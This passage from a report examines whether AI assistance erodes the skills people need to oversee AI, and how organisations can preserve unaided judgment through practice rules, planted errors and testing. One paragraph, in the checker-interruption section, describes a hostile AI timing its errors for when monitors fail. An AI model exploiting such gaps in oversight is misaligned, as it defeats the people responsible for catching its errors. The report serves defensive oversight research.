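Programmers who use a chatbot can ask for finished code and accept it, which is closer to oversight by selection. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks reliably faster.

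The quiz is unusually relevant because it tested developers' judgment of code without asking them to write any. Shen and Tamkin asked them to explain concepts, read code and find errors in it, skills the researchers consider necessary for supervising AI-written code. The gap between the groups was widest on finding errors, according to Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter. Developers without the chatbot had had more practice at this. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reported that they ran into about three errors each during the tasks, compared with one for the chatbot group.

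Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the chatbot users by how they had worked.

| How the developer used the chatbot | Developers | Time taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
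| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The developers in the top row worked somewhat like a conscientious overseer, who receives a finished proposal and then works out why it is right. Their result would be very encouraging, but there were only two of them. The developers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been keener or quicker to learn, and those in the bottom row may have asked for help with errors because they were already struggling.

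Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, studied students changing an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that Copilot had no clear effect on how well the students understood the program. Students who understood more also inspected and revised the code more often, but here too, either could have led to the other.

More than half of Shen and Tamkin's developers had been coding for at least seven years, but none knew the Trio library, so the chatbot group's lower quiz scores reflect a skill they had not learned. The quiz also came right after tasks of at most 35 minutes, so it is unclear whether that group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

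### School mathematics and fractions

The best-known classroom trial tested pupils' ability to produce answers rather than choose among them. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published results from nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without any help. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which would give the answer if asked. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints written with their teachers' guidance instead of the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

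| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No reliable difference |

The ordinary chatbot harmed learning, as did the button that revealed the best move in the chess training trial, which two of the same researchers also ran. In both trials, people's results during practice were a poor guide to what they had learned. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less.

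A low score without AI doesn't always mean someone has learned less or forgotten something. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some could consult GPT-5, which already had the solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes they lost access to it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

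In the first experiment, people who had been given the AI solved 57% of these last problems, while the others solved 74%. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed about a quarter of the unaided group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group.

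A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or less than a fifth of a problem per person out of three problems.

Within the AI group, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had the AI. But the few who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, even though they worked under nearly the same conditions as the group without it. So some of these differences must come from the kind of people who ask for answers, or from chance.

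Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, but people who had copied answers had less practice on the harder problems and may also have been less willing to try. In the first experiment, people who had been given the AI skipped 20% of the last problems, compared with 11% for the others, although the difference in the second experiment (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to make an effort, whereas an overseer usually has more at stake. Even so, a company that tests its reviewers on the same day it switches off the AI may be measuring irritation as well as skill.

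### Suggestions that people kept learning from

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina ran one of the few sets of experiments in which people made decisions with AI help and then without it. In the experiments, published in 2022, people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice and then took a test of what they had learned. People made better decisions while they had the advice, whether they saw a recommendation with an explanation or only the explanation. But only those who saw the explanation alone, and had to work out the decision themselves, learned from it.

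In a third arrangement, people made their own choice first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. They still did not learn, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence from Go and chess, since Go professionals study in roughly this way. Committing to an answer may not be enough if people then read the AI's reply and think no further about the question. Go professionals have good reason to review their mistakes, but an overseer whose employer makes her record a judgment before seeing the AI's might just record it and move on.

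Customer service provides a more hopeful example. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied over 5,000 support agents, many of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Agents reviewed single suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. As Shen and Tamkin note, the tool helped agents resolve about 15% more problems on average. New agents gained the most.

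The tool sometimes broke down, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents still handled chats faster than they had before they got the tool. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if accepting suggestions always reduced skill.

The agents may have benefited because the tool had learned from the company's best agents. New agents who sent its suggestions saw good replies to problems they would soon meet again, much as students learn from worked examples. But the breakdowns showed only how quickly agents could reply without the tool. Nobody checked whether they could recognise a bad suggestion, and they may have learned the tool's mistakes along with its good replies.

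Other workers have not kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. In another study they cite, consultants without technical training could do data science only while they had AI. A consultant who completes a few unfamiliar analyses has much less chance to learn from them than an agent who answers similar questions every day for months.

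### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than people have supervised chatbots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a flight simulator and removed some of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported that their minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

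This is close to what Bainbridge feared, because recognising a failed instrument is the supervisor's job. It also fits the finding that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. Physical skills may decline too. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite aviation research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

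In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported on a company that had permanently stopped using a program for fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how much value equipment loses each year. They found that accountants who had relied on the program no longer knew how to do parts of the work they were still responsible for, and had to learn them again. The problem came to light only after the program was gone. The study has no test scores, and because it covers only one company, it can't show how common such losses are.

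### Experienced choosers, the missing group

The table sorts these studies by the kind of help people had and by what researchers tested afterwards.

| Help | Later test of judging | Later test of producing |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Colonoscopy: a decline in Poland, none in Norway or Japan | Chess students: large gains |
| Answers on request | Programmers: learned less | School mathematics and fractions: lower scores |
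| Hints or explanations only | Nutrition: learned | School mathematics: no difference |
| One suggestion to accept or reject | Nutrition: did not learn | Customer service: kept their gains |
| Automation to supervise | Pilots: trouble recognising failures | Pilots: manual control mostly intact; accountants: had to relearn |
| Several options to choose from | No study | No study |

People tended to do worst when the AI had done the part of the work that they later had to do alone. Programmers who had the chatbot fix their errors scored lowest on the quiz, and people who copied answers to fraction problems solved fewer of the problems that followed. People who got alerts, hints or explanations still had to make the decision themselves, and they mostly held steady or improved. The Polish endoscopists, who also made every decision themselves, are a possible exception.

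The customer-service agents are another exception, because they improved even though the tool wrote replies for them. They had plenty of repetition, good examples and a lot to learn. An experienced overseer may get the same repetition, but if she already knows more than the AI's proposals can teach her, reading them helps her less, and she has more skill to lose through disuse.

No study described here followed experienced people who had stopped producing work themselves and only chose among an AI's proposals, then tested whether they could still tell good proposals from bad ones without help. The closest studies each cover part of this. The Polish endoscopists were experienced and had to use judgment, but they were looking for growths themselves rather than evaluating finished work. Gajos and Mamykina tested people's judgment after they had seen recommendations, but those people were not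 experts who had worked with recommendations for months or years. The support agents approved proposals for months, but the researchers measured how fast they worked alone, not how well they judged.

Evidence is also scarce on the broader question of whether AI erodes people's skills. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, including about 18,000 from 2025, and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, but the people who build these systems clearly pay the subject little attention. Health workers seem more concerned. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of American health workers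 in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

Researchers may not be able to fill this gap later. The Polish centres had records of their doctors' colonoscopies from before AI was introduced. Where reviewers have already worked with AI for several years and no such records exist, researchers can no longer collect them.

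## How much unaided judgment oversight needs and how to maintain it

Organisations have to decide how much unaided judgment their overseers should have before the missing studies are done. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, used a mathematical model to examine whether overseers need much of it if they will nearly always have an AI check beside them. In the model, an organisation's staff and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. They found that an organisation with an excellent checker may have good reason to let its staff's skill fade, but may then catch few errors when the checker fails.

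### How a better check can leave people less prepared

The model uses d′, the measure of how well someone separates flawed work from sound work. If two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who makes full use of a checker with a d′ of 2 reaches a combined d′ of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer alone would catch 44% of flaws, the checker alone 64%, and the two together 80%.

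In the simulation, people lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practise or train. Practice slows the work because people take longer than an AI would, so the organisation weighs that delay against the harm from missed errors. It bears all of that harm itself and knows that skill fades, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker.

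| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker stops practising because extra skill would hardly help while the checker works. If its staff were as skilled as those working with the weakest checker, it would catch 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3%. With the weakest checker, the same difference in skill raises the share of errors caught from 53% to 87%.

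Gan and Gan simulated these figures, choosing the costs and the rate of forgetting for illustration. The figures show how the mechanism could work, but not how large the effect is in any real workplace. The effect can reverse if an organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and catches fewer than half of all errors. A better checker can then make human skill more valuable. The squares also add up only if the person and the checker make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for an overseer who defers to the checker or learned her standards from it.

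The simulation also gives some support to measuring how well overseers judge with their tools rather than without them. In the long run, with checkers down a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common at all times, but a software change could disable a checker and introduce bugs at once. If errors were more than about 2.7 times as frequent during interruptions, and neither organisation had planned for this, the one with the best checker would miss more errors overall.

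A hostile AI system could also time its errors to coincide with an interruption. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, have assumed that human auditors catch every attack they examine. Gan and Gan propose using the auditors' measured detection rate instead. In their simulation, staff who have long worked with the best checker miss 78.5% of errors when it first fails, so an attacker who waited for that moment would usually succeed.

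### How large a reserve to keep

An organisation's reserve is the unaided judgment it still has when an AI check fails or when nobody can trust it. Training that starts after the failure may come too late. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to have any effect. If its skill is 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

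Skill here means the amount that training adds to d′², so the sum can be turned into a test score. If untrained people have a d′ of 0.5, as in the simulation, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, an organisation that must catch at least half of all errors throughout the four periods would need to catch about 60% at the start.

Catching 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much skill as catching 50%, and catching 99% takes about 6.3 times as much. But reviewers can also catch more errors by rejecting proposals more readily while the checker is down. If the least prepared organisation let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5%. A reviewer who sees 400 sound proposals would then reject 80 of them instead of 20, which an organisation might tolerate for a week.

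Some organisations need hardly any reserve of unaided judgment. A law firm that can postpone signing until its AI check works again loses only time, and a company may be able to suspend a service or bring in outside experts before the next important decision. A second automated check is enough if it doesn't fail along with the first. The reserve can also be smaller if trained people are due to arrive, or if checking by hand quickly restores the skill. A hospital that has to keep treating emergencies has fewer of these options.

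All of this assumes that someone notices the failure. A checker can keep running while the work drifts away from the cases it handles well, so Gan and Gan recommend testing it regularly on new cases. They would also test people with and without it, which can reveal deference. If a reviewer has a d′ of 1.6 alone and the checker has a d′ of 2.5, together they should reach about 3.0. If she scores only 2.6 with the checker, either the two make the same mistakes or she isn't making full use of what each of them knows. (The comparison works properly only if the checker gives a graded score, because a simple pass or fail discards information.)

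### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

An overseer who records her own verdict before seeing the AI's has to use her skill on the case, and the AI's answer can't anchor her. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including having them decide before they saw its suggestion. These designs made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they still accepted some. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such designs. The 2021 experiment measured deference, not lasting skill. In Gajos's later work on nutrition decisions, people who chose first and then read the AI's recommendation did not learn from it.

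Berger and colleagues propose keeping the AI's verdict from the person. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated from recorded judgments in ten datasets that this method would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice.

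The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When it correctly contradicted the first person, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice changed their minds 34% of the time. But when the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Those people had already got the case right, while the tiebreaker was seeing it for the first time, and cases that an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people.

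This is a serious drawback for oversight. Given how often the AI was right in these datasets, the method's advantage disappears if accepting a wrong AI answer does about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An organisation worried about rare but disastrous proposals could instead investigate every case where the first person objects, though this would cause more false alarms.

The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for the second role. Less experienced people would then judge every case unaided, which should be good practice if they later find out who was right. But the study contains no evidence on whether people who work this way keep their skill.

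Before reading a contract drafted by an AI, an overseer can write down what it needs to contain. If the AI offers her three drafts, she can rank them before seeing its own ranking. If each list takes five minutes to write, a lawyer who reviews 40 contracts a day would need more than three extra hours. Writing a list for every tenth contract would take her only 20 minutes a day, though she would have to write it before knowing whether the draft was any good.

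### Having to explain and defend a choice

A paper published online in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026 argues that AI can weaken or strengthen managers' judgment, depending on their working conditions. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, managers are most likely to lose skill when they are short of time and use AI as a shortcut, and most likely to gain it when they know they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often explain their answers badly, so a manager who must defend an answer has to work out the missing reasons herself.

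This theory still needs testing, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*. Nordqvist also describes a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports, and it doesn't establish that confidence in AI caused the difference.

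In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. An overseer who has to explain only her rejections probably has a similar incentive to approve. She should therefore also have to explain some of her approvals, including what she checked and why she preferred one proposal to the others.

A reviewer who is asked to explain an approval could have the AI write the explanation. A short conversation with a colleague is harder to fake, but it takes two people's time. A firm could choose a few approvals at random each week and ask the reviewer to defend them with the AI switched off. This would be hard to do for an agent's permission requests, which may come hundreds of times a day.

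### Planted errors

Because real threats are rare, airport software adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that people had mostly become readier to decide that nothing was there, while their ability to tell the images apart had changed little. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses.

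Planted errors may therefore do more to keep overseers alert than to maintain their skill. The errors could do both if overseers find out what they missed and why it mattered. A lawyer who sees one flawed draft every five weeks would see 50 more in that time if her firm planted an error in two drafts each workday.

The firm would also learn how well she detects planted errors. After ten weeks it would have planted 100, enough for a rough estimate of her d′ if it also recorded how often she rejected sound contracts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. To measure her unaided judgment, however, the firm would have to hide the AI's verdict on some contracts.

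Gan and Gan warn that a test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. In AI research, for example, a test might include an analysis that uses the wrong statistical test, or one that evaluates a model on data it has already seen. A reviewer could learn to spot both and still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception. An AI could easily write the planted errors, but it might leave out the kinds of flaws it tends to produce.

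The firm also has to remove each planted error before anyone relies on the work. At two a day, the lawyer would receive about 440 in a working year, and if the firm missed 1% of them, four or five flawed contracts would reach clients. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance. Overseers who fear for their jobs might concentrate on the planted errors instead of the real ones.

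### Regular work without AI

Some safety-critical professions already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the United States rules for nuclear reactor operators. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

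An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule ensures that pilots have flown recently, but not that they have flown much by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually. An employer could have the same problem if it recommends that overseers work without AI but doesn't record whether they do.

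Recent practice seems to matter for pilots. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to fly more or less, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The evidence for regular breaks from AI is mixed. The endoscopists in Poland and Japan all worked without AI on some days, but only those in Poland appeared to get worse.

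Applying the reactor rule to office work would take a lot of time, but not an unreasonable amount. Seven eight-hour shifts are 56 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter. If a lawyer spent those hours drafting contracts herself, and drafting took six times as long as reviewing an AI's draft, she would complete about 9% fewer contracts over the quarter.

For checking work, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum based on how many errors it needs people to catch. This is better than counting hours, because an experienced reviewer may need less practice than a new one, and some people could spend many hours on easy cases without improving.

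Unaided checking may not be enough for skills that people learn mainly by producing work themselves, such as noticing what a contract leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves, without AI. The experiments on learning suggest that overseers should also find out how well they did. An hour of unaided drafting a week may be far too little for a newcomer who has never drafted a contract.

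### Workload, monitoring and incentives

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, most from earlier research and a few new. Many are meant to save the overseer's attention for decisions that need it. An organisation can specify in advance what an agent may do without asking, have software check anything that requires no judgment, and let the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it. For example, reviewing 200 agent requests a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. If rules settled 180 of them, the user could spend five minutes on each of the other 20 in the same total time.

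These changes should reduce fatigue, but they don't necessarily maintain skill. Software that removes the easy errors leaves people fewer to learn from, and the remaining ones may be too difficult for a junior. Reviewing a whole batch at the end makes it easier to see how its parts fit together, but by then an agent may already have done something irreversible.

Monitoring could help an organisation notice that overseers have stopped reading the proposals. Possible signs include reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and review times that don't increase when the work gets more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. However, reviews can also get faster as expertise grows, so a manager would need planted errors or an unaided test to tell the difference. Overseers who know that their employer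 measures review time can also inflate it by leaving a proposal open while they do something else.

Scheduled breaks and shared shifts mainly reduce fatigue. Rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task could also give them practice in unaided judgment, but rotating between two assisted tasks would not. Employers can also remove targets that reward approving as much as possible, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit from each approval. A reviewer with a strong incentive to approve might let a flawed proposal through even if she were excellent at telling flawed proposals from sound ones (a high d′).

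Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several measures because some, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when the overseer's judgment is failing. This is sensible, but they present no trial of the combination. Each measure would add to the burden, and an organisation that introduced them all at once would have trouble telling which ones were worth keeping.

### What European law requires of overseers

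*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

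Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice or a schedule of unaided tests to maintain that competence. Article 26 also leaves an organisation free to arrange its own staff and resources to carry out oversight. A court might interpret "necessary competence" as competence at the time the overseer makes a decision, in which case an organisation whose overseers had lost the skill would be breaking the law. But such a breach could be hard to prove if nobody had tested the overseers.

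These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A standard on quality management came out that month, but the others for high-risk systems were still unfinished.

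The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, also weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The law left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit Article 14's requirements for some regulated products where other EU laws protect people at least as well.

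*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses the difficulty of enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that training and instructions did not prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether oversight is effective, which requires a clear standard of effectiveness.

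The World Economic Forum article proposes that the law should require reviewers to show they can override the system, not just to be present. A regulator could model such a rule on the reactor operators' tests, but would still have to decide which errors a recruiter or a loan officer must be able to catch, which is harder than listing the emergencies possible at a reactor. The high-risk rules also would not normally cover programmers reviewing AI-written code or raters comparing chatbot answers.

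### A test of whether skill fades

Gan and Gan propose an experiment for employers introducing an AI checker. Teams would get the checker in random order until all of them had it. Researchers would measure each person's unaided judgment before the rollout, then retest it periodically on new cases with the checker switched off. At any date, they could compare teams that had long used the checker with teams that had just received it or were still waiting. This would remove the effect of changes that affected everyone, such as a new kind of case.

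The researchers would also record how much people relied on the checker and how much practice and training they got. They could randomly assign some people to extra training to test whether it makes up for the practice that the checker replaced. If skill stayed the same despite much less practice, there would be much less reason to fear deskilling on that task. If extra training preserved skill cheaply, employers could keep the checker and pay for the training. The results could also show that people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, in which case adding the squares of their d′ values would overestimate how well they detect errors together.

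The experiment would have to be fairly large or fairly long. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures one person's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, but the middle organisation in the simulation would lose only 0.37 in one period without practice. By a rough calculation that ignores differences in how fast people forget, researchers would need about 150 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. After four periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.2, and 15 people per group would be enough.

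Researchers could study oversight by selection by introducing, one team at a time, a tool that supplies several ranked proposals rather than a checker. They could then test whether people can still tell good proposals from bad ones without the rankings. The last team would have to wait long enough for skill to fade in the first, because once every team has the tool, there is no comparison group.
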